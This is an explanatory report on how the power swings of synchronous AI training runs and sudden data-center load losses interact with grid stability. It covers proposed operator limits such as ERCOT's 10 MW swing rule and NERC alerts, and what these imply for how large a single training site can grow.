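# Will grid stability limit the size of single-site AI training clusters, or push training across several sites?

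## How a training run draws power and what could limit its site

Developers train the largest AI models on clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which stand close together and draw as much electricity as a city. Grid operators have to match generation to demand at every moment. They have long relied on millions of customers switching equipment on and off at different times, which makes combined demand change slowly and predictably. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) calls this load diversity. In a training cluster, by contrast, one program makes all the chips compute and pause together, so the cluster's demand can rise and fall by a large fraction within seconds. The cluster may also disconnect itself when the grid's voltage dips, which removes its entire demand at once.

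Both kinds of behaviour affect grid stability, which is a grid's ability to keep its frequency and voltage within narrow ranges after a disturbance. If these behaviours become unacceptable above some cluster size, developers will have to stop enlarging clusters at one site, pay for equipment that steadies the load, or split a training run across several sites.

### One training step

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, in a long series of small updates called steps. In synchronous training, all chips finish a step and combine their results before any starts the next. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes the sequence within a step. Each chip runs its own portion of a batch of training data through the model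 to obtain predictions, then works backwards from the errors to compute gradients, which give the direction in which each weight should change. The chips have processed different data, so their gradients differ. An exchange called an all-reduce sums or averages the gradients and gives every chip the result. All copies of the model then receive the same update, and the next step begins.

During the computing phase, the chips' arithmetic units run at or near full use, and power stays close to the maximum the chip is designed to sustain. During the communication phase, those units do little work, and power can fall close to the idle level. Engineers shorten this pause by overlapping some of the communication with computing, but Choukse and colleagues note that most such training jobs still have a significant synchronisation period at the end of each step.

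Estimates of the resulting power swing, the difference between peak and minimum demand, often start from the chip alone. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes that an NVIDIA H100 draws 700 W under load and about 100 W at idle. Losses in the power supplies raise the difference from about 600 W to 667 W per chip on the grid side, or about 67 MW for 100,000 chips. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on 50,000 chips that draws 35 MW when computing and 7 MW when communicating, a smaller swing of 560 W per chip.

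Power draw in measured servers does not fall quite so far. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues, 2026) cites readings from servers with eight H100s each, which drew about 82% of their maximum power when computing and about 25% in the dips. If all the equipment at a site with 1,000 MW of computing capacity followed that pattern in a single job, the swing would be around 575 MW, though this figure is extrapolated from single servers. According to the paper, there is no public measurement of the swing at a whole facility, so the "hundreds of megawatts" in much of the literature rest on calculation and on operators' own accounts.

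The calculation has a sound basis, though, because lockstep prevents the dips from cancelling. If 10,000 servers paused at random moments, the typical fluctuation in their total demand would be 100 times that of one server, because it grows with the square root of their number. In lockstep it is 10,000 times as large. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the language model Llama-2 70B was trained further on different numbers of servers, the standard deviation of power rose linearly with the number of servers, as expected if they run in lockstep. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), an account of a Meta cluster with 83,000 chips, reports offsets of milliseconds between the power peaks of different chips and racks. But such offsets would barely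 smooth the pauses of about 0.65 seconds that Chaudhary and colleagues identified in a published trace from a multi-server rack.

The frequency of the swing matters as well as its size. Choukse and colleagues report drops that recur at intervals ranging from a second or less to tens of seconds. The swing repeats with each training step, so a four-second step gives a frequency of 0.25 Hz. Steps of one to ten seconds cover the range from 0.1 to 1 Hz, in which distant groups of generators on a large grid can exchange power back and forth. Such an oscillation responds to the part of the swing at the matching frequency. For a rectangular swing of size ΔP, with a share d of each step spent computing, the part at the step frequency is a sine wave of amplitude (2/π) × ΔP × sin(πd). *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion* sets d at 0.8, which gives the 67 MW swing an amplitude of about 25 MW at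 that frequency, or 50 MW from peak to trough. Longer pauses would raise this figure even if the chips drew no less power during them.

### Checkpoints, failures and job starts

Developers save the state of a run at intervals so that a fault does not destroy weeks of work. During each save, called a checkpoint, the chips write the model's weights to storage and largely stop computing. Chaudhary and colleagues model a checkpoint every ten to twenty minutes, lasting between thirty seconds and three minutes, with servers at roughly 28% of their maximum power. Power drops no further than in an all-reduce, but it stays low for far longer, so the surplus energy is proportionally larger. A 500 MW fall in demand leaves generators with a surplus of about 90 kWh if it lasts 0.65 seconds, and nearly 17 MWh if it lasts two minutes.

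A failure has a similar effect, but not on a schedule. In synchronous training, the chips need one another's results to complete a step, so one broken component can idle the whole job. The operators then restart the job and load the last checkpoint before training resumes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a training run on 504 GPUs, treats this loading as a separate phase and identifies it by heavy reading from storage while chip utilisation is below 50%.

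When a training job starts, all its chips go from idle to full power, and when it ends, they return to idle. These changes in demand can last for hours or days, unlike those caused by a checkpoint. Bashir and colleagues put the ramp rate, the speed at which demand changes, at tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when thousands of chips start together, enter or leave a checkpoint, or recover from a fault. According to Jensen and colleagues, a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 megawatts per minute.

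The importance of these slower changes depends on what else the facility runs. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that a facility's peak demand and minute-to-minute variation depend on when jobs arrive and leave, rather than on the steps within each job. They tested their model against a simulated 10 MW facility running many jobs of at most 256 servers each. Peak demand in the simulation was about 2.6 times the average when jobs occupied 20% of the servers, and about 1.2 times the average when they occupied 80%. A site that uses most of its chips for one long run has fewer starts and stops, but each one changes power demand by nearly the site's whole load.

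### Sites, regions and synchronous grids

A site is one campus of data-center buildings that connects to the grid at one place. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and stand near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart). The meaning of "region" is less settled. Ardestani and colleagues use it for five Meta buildings of about 30 MW each, which amount to a single site. For questions about the grid, it is more useful to define a region as a wider area in which several sites depend on the same transmission lines, so that one fault can disturb the voltage at all of them.

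A synchronous grid is larger still, an area whose generators all turn in step and so share one frequency. The three main ones in the United States are the Eastern, Western and Texas grids. A change in a site's demand affects frequency across its whole synchronous grid, but its effect on voltage is mostly local. A campus's share of total demand depends on the area it is measured against. Bashir and colleagues calculate that a 10 GW campus would equal 11.7% of peak demand in the Texas system but 6.2% in PJM, a large operating area within the Eastern grid.

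No site comes near 10 GW yet. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for a single data center had risen from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026, and estimated that it was doubling every ten months. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, held the record in June, and Epoch AI's database put it at 1,246 MW by late November 2026. The table combines the database's November estimates with the planned final sizes in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A dash means the site was not among the five largest in that list.

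| Site and company | Operating, MW | Planned, MW |
|---|---:|---:|
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,531 (2027) |
| New Carlisle, Amazon | 1,037 | 1,925 (2028) |
| Stargate Abilene, Oracle | 824 | – |
| Prometheus, Meta | 676 | – |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft | 636 | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, Microsoft | – | 2,263 (2028) |
| Stargate New Mexico, OpenAI | – | 1,750 (2028) |
| Hyperion, Meta | – | 1,632 (2028) |

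Some announced figures are larger. The developer Crusoe says it has designed a 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming to grow to 10 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025). Other figures combine several sites. The Stargate programme, for example, should exceed 9 GW by 2029, according to an April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, but it is spread across Abilene and six other US locations.

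The table shows the capacity of computing equipment, which Epoch AI estimates from satellite images, permits and company documents. It expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cooling and other equipment add 20–50%, so Colossus 2 could need 1.5–1.9 GW in total at full load. But average consumption at such sites is typically 60–80% of capacity. The cooling plant responds to heat over minutes, so it contributes little to power swings that repeat every few seconds.

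A large site may run several separate jobs instead of one large one. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI itself as the users of Colossus 2. If their jobs run independently, their training steps will not coincide, and the site's power draw will swing less than its total size suggests.

### Capacity, swings and load loss

Three limits could stop a site from growing. The first is capacity, meaning how many megawatts the site can obtain and by when. This limit would apply even to a data center whose demand never varied. Epoch AI's 2025 report quotes the head of NextEra, the largest utility in the United States, as saying that some locations could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". The report says that connection requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months to process. Transmission lines also limit capacity, since even the strongest corridors in the country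 carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Developers have avoided part of the delay, chiefly by generating power on site at first, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest projects go from empty land to operation in under two years.

The limit on swings restricts how much a site's demand may vary while it operates. A utility can limit the ramp rate, the variation at particular frequencies, or the size of the swing. The permitted swing is the largest short-term change in demand that the utility accepts from a site. A site's swing depends on the training job and on the equipment between the chips and the grid, so two sites of equal size can have very different swings. An operator can also reduce the swing without removing chips. Meta did so on its 83,000-chip cluster by running dummy calculations during pauses in computation.

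Load loss is a sudden, large drop in demand, usually because a site's own protective equipment disconnects it after a voltage disturbance. In July 2024, a transmission line fault in Northern Virginia caused data centers drawing a total of about 1.5 GW to disconnect from the grid within seconds, leaving generators producing more power than was being used. A steady load can disconnect as easily as a fluctuating one, so batteries that smooth the power swings from training steps do not prevent load loss unless they also help the site stay connected.

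Only power swings and loss of load are limits of grid stability, and the literature does not always separate these from limits of capacity. Epoch AI's 2025 report lists stability as a separate reason for smaller sites, but illustrates it partly with the observation that 10 GW exceeds the consumption of entire US states, which is equally a problem of supply. Ardestani and colleagues call electric power the most significant bottleneck in AI development, ahead of chip supply, but they are referring to capacity. They planned to run each chip at 960 W instead of 1,200 W to fit more chips into a fixed 150 MW. Jensen and colleagues describe the danger of grid damage and blackouts from training loads as a major impediment to new data centers, and say that some projects have been refused for this reason. They cite only one source for the refusals, and their paper proposes a device to remove the swings,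 so their claim should be checked against actual projects before it is given much weight.

### When a limit binds

A limit binds if relaxing it would lead developers to build larger sites. Suppose a utility offers a site 2 GW of supply but permits its demand to swing by at most 100 MW. If the site's swing with its present equipment equals 10% of its demand, the site can grow only to 1 GW. Only the swing limit binds, since raising the supply offer to 3 GW would not let the site grow any larger.

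Suppose the developer installs batteries that halve the swing to 5% of demand. The permitted swing would then allow a 2 GW site. If the utility also refuses to risk suddenly losing more than 1.5 GW of load, that limit caps the site at 1.5 GW. A developer who wants only 800 MW would not reach any of the limits. In general, the largest permissible site is the smallest of three numbers: the available supply, the permitted swing divided by the swing's share of demand, and the largest load loss that the grid can tolerate.

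If the batteries are cheap compared with the chips, the swing limit adds to the budget but has almost no influence on the size of the site. If they are expensive or take years to obtain, the developer may prefer two sites of 1 GW each, provided that the training run can be split between them.

Direct evidence of a binding limit is scarce because it requires knowing what a company would have built without that limit. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came close to providing it on a podcast quoted in Epoch AI's 2025 report, when he said the company would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. By his account, capacity was Meta's binding limit, and more of it would have allowed larger clusters, up to the size at which the utility would no longer accept the power swings or load loss.

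## How large a power swing the grid accepts from one site

Choukse and colleagues describe three limits that a utility's specification can combine. The first limits the ramp rate, with separate values for rises and falls. The second, which they call the dynamic power range, limits how far power can swing within a short time, often less than a second, before the ramp limits apply. The third limits fluctuation at critical frequencies, where a repeated swing could set generators or transmission lines oscillating.

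The paper's example of a frequency cap allows at most 20% of the fluctuations' total energy to fall between 0.1 and 20 Hz. Such a cap limits the pattern of the swings but not their size. A site whose demand varies by only 2 MW could fail if the variation repeats every second, while a site with very slow 500 MW swings could pass. The paper gives no megawatt figures for the ramp rate or the permitted swing, and it notes that specifications vary by utility.

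A specification needs all three parts because each misses some fluctuations. In the job that Choukse and colleagues measured on racks of H100 chips, most of the fluctuation energy lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Jensen and colleagues analysed a trace based on the same measurements and found that the largest dips came about 22 seconds apart (0.045 Hz). A cap that starts at 0.1 Hz would miss this rhythm, though it would register the faster components within each dip. A ramp limit or a permitted swing would catch the dips directly. But a swing of a few megawatts could satisfy both limits and still do harm if it repeated at the natural frequency of a nearby generator.

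### Frequencies at which the grid resonates

An oscillating system responds most strongly to pushes that repeat at its natural frequency. Each push adds energy in time with the motion, so the oscillation grows until damping removes as much energy per cycle as the pushes supply. The table lists the three ranges of natural frequency that Choukse and colleagues distinguish on a grid. The last column follows from the timing of training steps.

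| Frequency | What oscillates | What in a training job could drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Distant groups of generators joined by long transmission lines | Steps longer than one second |
| About 1–2.5 Hz | Generators in one power plant or in neighbouring plants | Steps of 0.4 to 1 second |
| 7 Hz to over 100 Hz | Turbine sections and the generator, twisting against each other on one shaft | Abrupt edges of slower swings, or brief pauses within a step |

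The usual precedent for the lowest range is an event in January 2019, when a faulty generating unit in Florida drove an oscillation of about 200 MW until operators took the unit out of service. Choukse and colleagues say the event caused no serious disruption. Jensen and colleagues, who put the frequency at 0.25 Hz, attribute it to an oscillating load and report damaged generators hundreds of miles away. The accounts conflict on cause and harm, so the event is better evidence that a swing of this size can spread than that it damages generators. By the estimate given earlier, one synchronous job across a site with 1,000 MW of computing capacity could produce a swing of 575 MW, more than twice as large.

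The measured job's power swings at 0.2–3 Hz, below shaft frequencies, but a slow swing with abrupt edges also contains faster components. In a rectangular swing of size ΔP, the component at n times the step frequency has an amplitude of at most (2/π) × ΔP / n. A 500 MW swing that repeats every four seconds could therefore contain up to 11 MW at 7 Hz, which is 28 times the step frequency. More gradual edges would reduce this figure. Power can also fluctuate at shaft frequencies directly. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes jobs that communicate every 25 to 50 milliseconds, which puts the fluctuation itself at 20 to 40 Hz.

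Grid operators have already seen large loads oscillate in this range. Yazdanpanah's (2025) presentation on large loads in Texas lists an oscillation of about 40 MW in July 2024 and another of about 50 MW from peak to trough, at roughly 23 Hz, that October. Neither entry mentions a training job. In Northern Virginia, the utility Dominion Energy traced a sustained 14.7 Hz oscillation to a single data-center campus. Mughees and colleagues attribute it to the campus's power electronics interacting with a weak part of the network, which can happen whatever the chips are computing. These cases show that a large load can disturb the grid at shaft frequencies, but not how often synchronous training does so.

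### A fixed limit and a growing site

If the local grid tolerates a swing of A megawatts from one site, whatever the site's size, a site that draws P megawatts can vary its demand by up to a share A/P. The table gives this share for a limit of 50 MW and for the 10 MW limit that the Texas grid operator has proposed. It also shows how much of the swing the site would have to remove if its demand fell by 57% in each pause, as the server readings cited earlier suggest.

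| Site running one job | Allowed share, A = 50 MW | Swing to remove | Allowed share, A = 10 MW | Swing to remove |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 MW | 50% | 12% | 10% | 82% |
| 1 GW | 5% | 91% | 1% | 98.2% |
| 5 GW | 1% | 98.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

Jensen and colleagues report a steeper fall of 80% for racks of H100s. If a whole site's demand fell that far, a 50 MW limit on swings would restrict an unsmoothed site to about 63 MW. The fall is smaller across a whole site, even when the site runs a single job. Chips account for only a little over half of a server's provisioned power, according to Choukse and colleagues, and the other components do not all pause with them. A 575 MW swing in 1,000 MW of computing equipment is 38–48% of the site's full demand, which includes cooling and other equipment.

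These corrections matter little for a gigawatt site. If demand swings by 40%, a 50 MW limit still permits only 125 MW of unsmoothed demand. A gigawatt site running one synchronous job is eight times that size, so it would have to smooth its demand whichever estimate is right.

The argument is weak where it assumes that A stays fixed. Jensen and colleagues express their limits on ramp rate and frequency content as fractions of the data center's peak load. Under such limits, a 5 GW site may swing 50 times as many megawatts as a 100 MW site, so growth makes compliance no harder. A limit set in fixed megawatts matches the physics better, because a generator's shaft responds to the megawatts that reach it, not to the share of the site's peak load they represent. A very large site will usually connect at a stronger point on the network, so A probably rises somewhat with P, but nothing suggests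 that it rises in proportion.

### Why the permitted swing differs between places

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the Texas grid operator, has developed a way to calculate the limit for any location. The method, described in *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026), starts with the generators near the site. For each one, it divides the cyclic torque that the shaft can endure indefinitely by the factor by which the shaft amplifies a swing in electrical power. In the paper's example, the shaft can endure 10% of its rated torque and the amplification is tenfold, so the power at the generator's terminals may vary by 1% of its rating, or 1 MW for a 100 MW generator. The amplification depends on how closely the swing matches the shaft's natural frequencies and how long it persists.

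The next step is to calculate how much of the site's swing reaches each generator. If a 100 MW generator with a 1 MW tolerance received 20% of the swing, the site could vary by only 5 MW, compared with 50 MW if the generator received 2%. The generator that reaches its tolerance first sets the limit for the location. All sites there share that limit, so once one site uses the whole allowance, any later site must keep its demand almost flat.

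Grid strength also affects the result. On a strong grid, voltage moves little when a customer draws more or less current. Engineers measure strength by short-circuit capacity, roughly the power that would flow into a fault at the customer's connection point. Mughees and colleagues simulated a 1 GW data center and lowered the short-circuit capacity from 6 to 2 gigavolt-amperes, which are close to gigawatts for this purpose. The damping ratio of the main voltage oscillation fell from 0.227 to 0.150. In a simple oscillator driven at its natural frequency, the response is inversely proportional to the damping ratio, so the same power swing would produce an oscillation about 50% larger. The simulated oscillation still died away in every case that met the operating constraints, and Mughees and colleagues found no general threshold of grid strength or site size.

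A site's location also affects how much it drives slow oscillations between distant groups of generators. Points on the network differ in how much they participate in such an oscillation, and some barely participate at all. Mughees and colleagues explain that a megawatt of fluctuating load drives the oscillation in proportion to how much its connection point participates. Two equally strong connection points can therefore have different limits on power swings at frequencies below 1 Hz.

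A site that runs on its own turbines, separate from any larger grid, has far fewer generators to share the swing. When demand falls by ΔP, frequency initially rises at a rate of ΔP × f₀ / (2 × H × S), where f₀ is the normal frequency, S is the combined rating of the running generators, and H is how many seconds the energy stored in their rotation could supply that rated power. With f₀ at 60 Hz and H at 4 seconds, a 100 MW fall in demand raises frequency by 0.025 Hz per second on a 30 GVA grid, and by 0.5 Hz per second on 1.5 GVA of on-site turbines.

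Jensen and colleagues give the normal band for US grids as 59.9 to 60.1 Hz. If frequency may move by 0.1 Hz during a 0.65-second pause, and the generators cannot adjust within that time, the 30 GVA grid could accept a swing of about 615 MW and the on-site turbines about 31 MW. The 615 MW limit is based only on frequency, and the shafts of generators near the site could require a much lower limit.

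The owner of an isolated site can let frequency vary more because the site serves no other customers, but its turbines must still withstand the power swings. If their shafts tolerate the 1% variation in the ERCOT example, 1.5 GW of turbines could withstand only about 15 MW of continuous swing at a damaging frequency. On-site generation therefore makes the swings harder to accommodate unless the site adds storage or joins a larger grid.

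### Limits that operators have published

ERCOT has proposed the clearest published limit on the kind of power swings that training produces. Zhang and Rose considered three approaches in January 2026: a separate limit for each project, a common limit with stricter terms for risky projects, and one limit for every large load. Separate limits would let each load swing as far as its location allows. They would also require detailed simulations, which planners would have to repeat whenever a load's behaviour changed, as it can with new software. Another difficulty was that generator owners could not say exactly how much torque variation their machines would tolerate.

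In February, ERCOT proposed a uniform limit. *Large Load Power Variation Requirement Consideration* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) suggested that no load, whatever its size, should repeatedly change its demand by more than 10 MW within any five seconds. Zhang and Rose simulated swings at every connection point of 100 kV or more and counted the power stations where the variation exceeded 1% of a generator's rating. The count rose steeply as the swing increased from 5 to 25 MW, and they concluded that even a modestly higher limit would let one load affect many more generators over a much wider area. They called the assessment preliminary, and the 1% tolerance was an assumption they applied across the system.

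The proposal was still under discussion in June. Zhang and Rose (2026), in *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion*, kept the 10 MW and five-second figures but restricted the measurement to fluctuations between 0.1 and 55 Hz. The February version exempted infrequent steps, such as a large job that stops. The June wording drops "repetitively", so the treatment of a single failed job depends on how ERCOT defines any exceptions. Texas approved a rule for large computational loads on 9 July, effective 1 August. According to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), its new sections cover whether loads stay connected when voltage or frequency is disturbed, not how much their power may swing.

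Most other published numbers are limits on ramp rates, measured over minutes. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of nine grid operators and reports limits of 10 MW per minute in Alberta and up to 60 MW per minute in Denmark. Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern United States, caps ramps at 20 MW per minute in normal operation. At these rates, a change of 1 GW would take 100 minutes in Alberta, 50 minutes under Southern Company's cap and about 17 minutes in Denmark.

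The effect of a 10 MW per minute limit on training depends on how the operator measures it. If the limit applied at every instant, demand could change by only 0.1 MW during a 0.65-second pause, which is far stricter than ERCOT's proposal. If it applied to averages over several minutes, it would hardly restrict the swings from training steps, because demand returns to its earlier level within seconds. Choukse and colleagues note that utilities usually compare planned with actual demand over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. A ramp limit measured that way would govern how a job starts and stops, but a utility would still need a permitted swing or a frequency cap to control the swings within each step.

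Some grid operators set separate requirements for periodic oscillation, load fluctuation and ramping. IESO's *Technical Requirements for Large Computational Loads Connecting to the Ontario Power System* has a section on each. Many rules are still changing. *Large Load Performance Requirements*, a table compiled by the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid engineers, includes both final and draft documents, with Finland's among the drafts. No permitted swing appears to be public for Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene or any other site of about a gigawatt.

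There is no national number in the United States either. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's large grids, issued its highest level of alert on 4 May 2026. In NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), the term "computational load" covers AI training, cryptocurrency mining and conventional data centers. The alert lists seven actions for the organisations that plan, own and operate the grid:

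1. Planners should collect data on each load, including its minimum and maximum demand, its expected maximum ramp rate in megawatts per minute, its protection settings and its use.
2. Planners should study how much more load each area can take before voltage or frequency becomes unstable, and which faults could lead to large losses of load.
3. Planning coordinators should require a new review when a load grows, changes its electrical settings or takes on a very different use, such as AI training in a former cryptocurrency mine.
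4. Transmission owners should test new facilities before normal operation, where possible at full load, at no load and with voltage 10% above and below normal.
5. Planners and transmission owners should correct weaknesses on the grid side that could interrupt supply after an ordinary fault, and should work with customers on staying connected through disturbances.
6. Transmission owners should install recorders that capture a facility's electrical behaviour during disturbances.
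7. Grid operators should set up direct communication with facilities so that they can issue instructions in normal and emergency conditions.

None of these actions sets a maximum swing or ramp rate. The ramp data in the first action would also describe a training job poorly, because a figure in megawatts per minute does not show how often demand falls and recovers within each minute. Mughees and colleagues report that the alert identifies AI training as one of the most likely sources of forced oscillations, but the alert contains no such ranking.

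The organisations had to acknowledge the alert and report by 3 August on their progress with its seven actions. They face no penalty for leaving the actions undone, although NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes them as ones that the organisations "must implement". NERC's guideline of 1 May on the risks of large loads is also non-binding, so its recommendations limit a site only if a utility adopts them.

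NERC is preparing binding standards for computational loads. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC on 16 July to file them by the end of the year. Any limit on power swings in those standards is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

### Swings at the chips and swings at the grid

All these limits apply where the site connects to the grid, so the chips' power draw can still swing as far as the training job requires. Jensen and colleagues demonstrated a prototype that places filters and a battery between a rack and its supply. When the rack's power fell by 80% almost at once, the power drawn from the supply changed gradually over tens of seconds. The prototype handled only 10 kW, so it supports the principle but doesn't show how well equipment would perform at a gigawatt site.

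The maximum site size under a swing limit depends on how well the site smooths its demand. Under ERCOT's 10 MW limit, a site whose demand still swings by 1% after smoothing could grow to 1 GW, and one whose demand swings by 0.2% could grow to 5 GW. The limit would set an absolute maximum size only if no available equipment could reduce the remaining swing further.

Jensen and colleagues show that a data center complies if every rack complies, but this holds because their limits scale with the size of the load. If the limit were a fixed number of megawatts, a larger site would need better smoothing in each rack or additional equipment for the whole site. The same job drives all the racks, so the swings that remain after smoothing add up. If each rack still swung by 1%, the total swing would be 10 MW at a 1 GW site and 20 MW at a 2 GW site, so a fixed limit of 15 MW would allow only the smaller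 site.

The operator also needs instruments that can detect a breach. *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement*, by ERCOT's engineers (Zhang and Rose, 2026), says that recorders may have to take more than 30 samples a second. A recorder taking 30 cannot correctly represent an oscillation above 15 Hz, such as the 23 Hz event of 2024. Covering the proposed band up to 55 Hz would take more than 110 samples a second. Under the February proposal, ERCOT would review these measurements regularly and work with the parties concerned to correct any breach. The proposal does not mention automatic disconnection.

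A strict limit could help large sites connect. Zhang and Rose argue that a load that keeps its swings below 10 MW would not need a time-consuming study of its effect on every nearby generator, which may require data that are very hard to get. A looser limit would give each site more freedom but require those studies, which could become impractical in areas with many loads and generators. ERCOT's approach shifts the work from planners to the developer, who must smooth the site's demand before it reaches the grid.

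## Sudden loss of a whole site's demand

A site that keeps its power swings below 10 MW can still drop its entire demand from the grid in a fraction of a second. Generators continue at their previous output for a moment, and the surplus energy speeds them up, which raises frequency. Voltage near the site also rises, because the lines carry less power while the equipment that supported voltage under heavy load stays connected. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, planners have historically prepared for the loss of large generators but not for large simultaneous losses of load. Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* reports that NERC compares losing 1,500 MW of data centers to a large nuclear plant suddenly coming online.

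When a large load disappears, generators have to lower their output, and those already at their minimum cannot. High frequency or voltage can also make other equipment disconnect, and if many generators trip, the surplus of power can turn into a shortage. *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025) describes the loss of about 1,600 MW of load near Odessa, Texas, in December 2022, only a tenth of it from large electronic loads. Frequency reached 60.235 Hz, and two generators supplying 112 MW tripped, though grid faults, rather than the high frequency, may have caused them to trip.

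### From a line fault to backup power

The usual trigger is a short circuit on a transmission line. Voltage drops across the surrounding area until circuit breakers isolate the line, normally in less than a tenth of a second. Many of these faults clear by themselves, so the breakers automatically reconnect the line after a pause. If the fault is still there, each attempt to reconnect causes another voltage dip.

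Inside a data center, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over within milliseconds. The computers keep running, but their demand vanishes from the grid. NERC found that what happens next depends on the design:

- A battery UPS usually returns the load to the grid soon after voltage recovers.
- A rotary UPS, which uses a flywheel and a diesel engine, typically keeps the load until staff transfer it back by hand.
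- Some data centers count the dips. Typically, three within a minute move the load to backup power, where it stays until staff reconnect it.

From the owner's point of view, the equipment is working as intended when it disconnects. POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by an Amazon electrical engineer, explains that owners choose cautious settings because a transfer to battery costs almost nothing, while a lost rack is very expensive. Owners also reuse designs across campuses, so separate facilities respond alike. A training campus with one owner may well have more uniform equipment than a district of unrelated data centers, and so be more likely to disconnect all at once.

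### The Northern Virginia events

On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line. The initial fault and the attempts to restore the line caused six dips in 82 seconds, in which voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centers dropped about 1,500 MW of load. About 1,260 MW of that dropped at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the dip counters, and found that utility equipment disconnected none of the load. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz. Voltage rose to 1.07 times normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks, which raise voltage, to bring it down.

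In *Data Center Event*, Bauer (2025) counts about 60 separate load points at 25 to 30 substations, each losing 2 to 85 MW, so no single site caused the total loss.

A loss of similar size occurred in February 2025, and a much larger one followed on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the grid operator PJM's account and Dominion's preliminary findings. A conductor pulled out of its sleeve on a 230 kV line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. Breakers correctly cleared the fault in two to three cycles, or at most 50 milliseconds, and did so again at each attempt to restore the line. Dominion recorded a loss of 2,970 MW of demand and, about a minute later, another 1,099 MW. Demand across PJM fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a net loss of nearly 3.8 GW.

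PJM attributes the second loss to the high voltage caused by the first. Dominion's timeline allows for a further cause. In the 15 seconds before the second loss, the breakers had closed onto the fault twice more, which would have caused new voltage dips. Either way, one loss can lead to another within a minute.

Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, about twice as far above 60 Hz as in July 2024. Automatic controls and operators disconnected capacitor banks, and operators connected reactors, which lower voltage. PJM cut generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes; the standard allows 30. The data centers returned within half an hour. The event did no serious harm, but David Souder, PJM's head of system operations, told a committee in September that this type of operation was "unsustainable", as PJM (2026) reported.

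### The largest loss a grid can survive

Operators run the grid so that it would survive any single failure, called a contingency, such as the loss of a line, a transformer or a power station. Once one fault can disconnect several gigawatts of demand, operators have to plan for that loss as well. The largest loss of demand the grid can survive then limits how much load a single fault may disconnect.

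ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, puts the largest sudden loss of demand before frequency may become unstable at 3,200 MW (Huang, 2026, *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load*). In October 2025 it was still using a threshold of 2,600 MW (ERCOT, 2025). The limit depends on how far generators and batteries can reduce the power they supply. The original analysis used the most limiting case in ERCOT's operating records, 2:47 a.m. on 12 March 2024, when they had little room to do so. Batteries provided 582 MW of that room (ERCOT, 2025, *FAQ*). More batteries could raise the limit again, while a night with less room to reduce supply could lower it.

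In June 2026, ERCOT proposed to make 3,200 MW a formal planning limit on the total load lost in one contingency. If a new load would breach that limit, planners would first look for transmission upgrades costing less than $200 million. If they found none, they could allocate less capacity to the load, and operators could curtail demand in real time. These measures would cap a site's size directly, but the proposal was still pending when Huang presented it.

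A separate rule, approved in May 2025, limits the load that can lose supply when breakers isolate faulted equipment. For projects that submitted their connection study on or after 1 June 2025, the failure of one element, or of two circuits on the same towers, may cut off no more than 1,000 MW in this way. Load that disconnects itself because of a voltage dip does not count towards the 1,000 MW but would count towards the 3,200 MW.

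The table applies both numbers to campuses of different sizes, measured by full demand, on the assumption that no other customer trips in the same fault.

| Campus | Demand relative to 3,200 MW | Share that must stay connected | Fewest blocks of 1,000 MW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 GW | 31% | None | 1 |
| 5 GW | 156% | 36% | 5 |
| 10 GW | 313% | 68% | 10 |

Today's Texas sites are well below the threshold. Stargate Abilene has 824 MW of computing equipment, which implies a total demand of about 1.0 to 1.2 GW with cooling. The planned Fairwater site in Wisconsin would need 2.7 to 3.4 GW on the same basis, but it is on the much larger Eastern grid.

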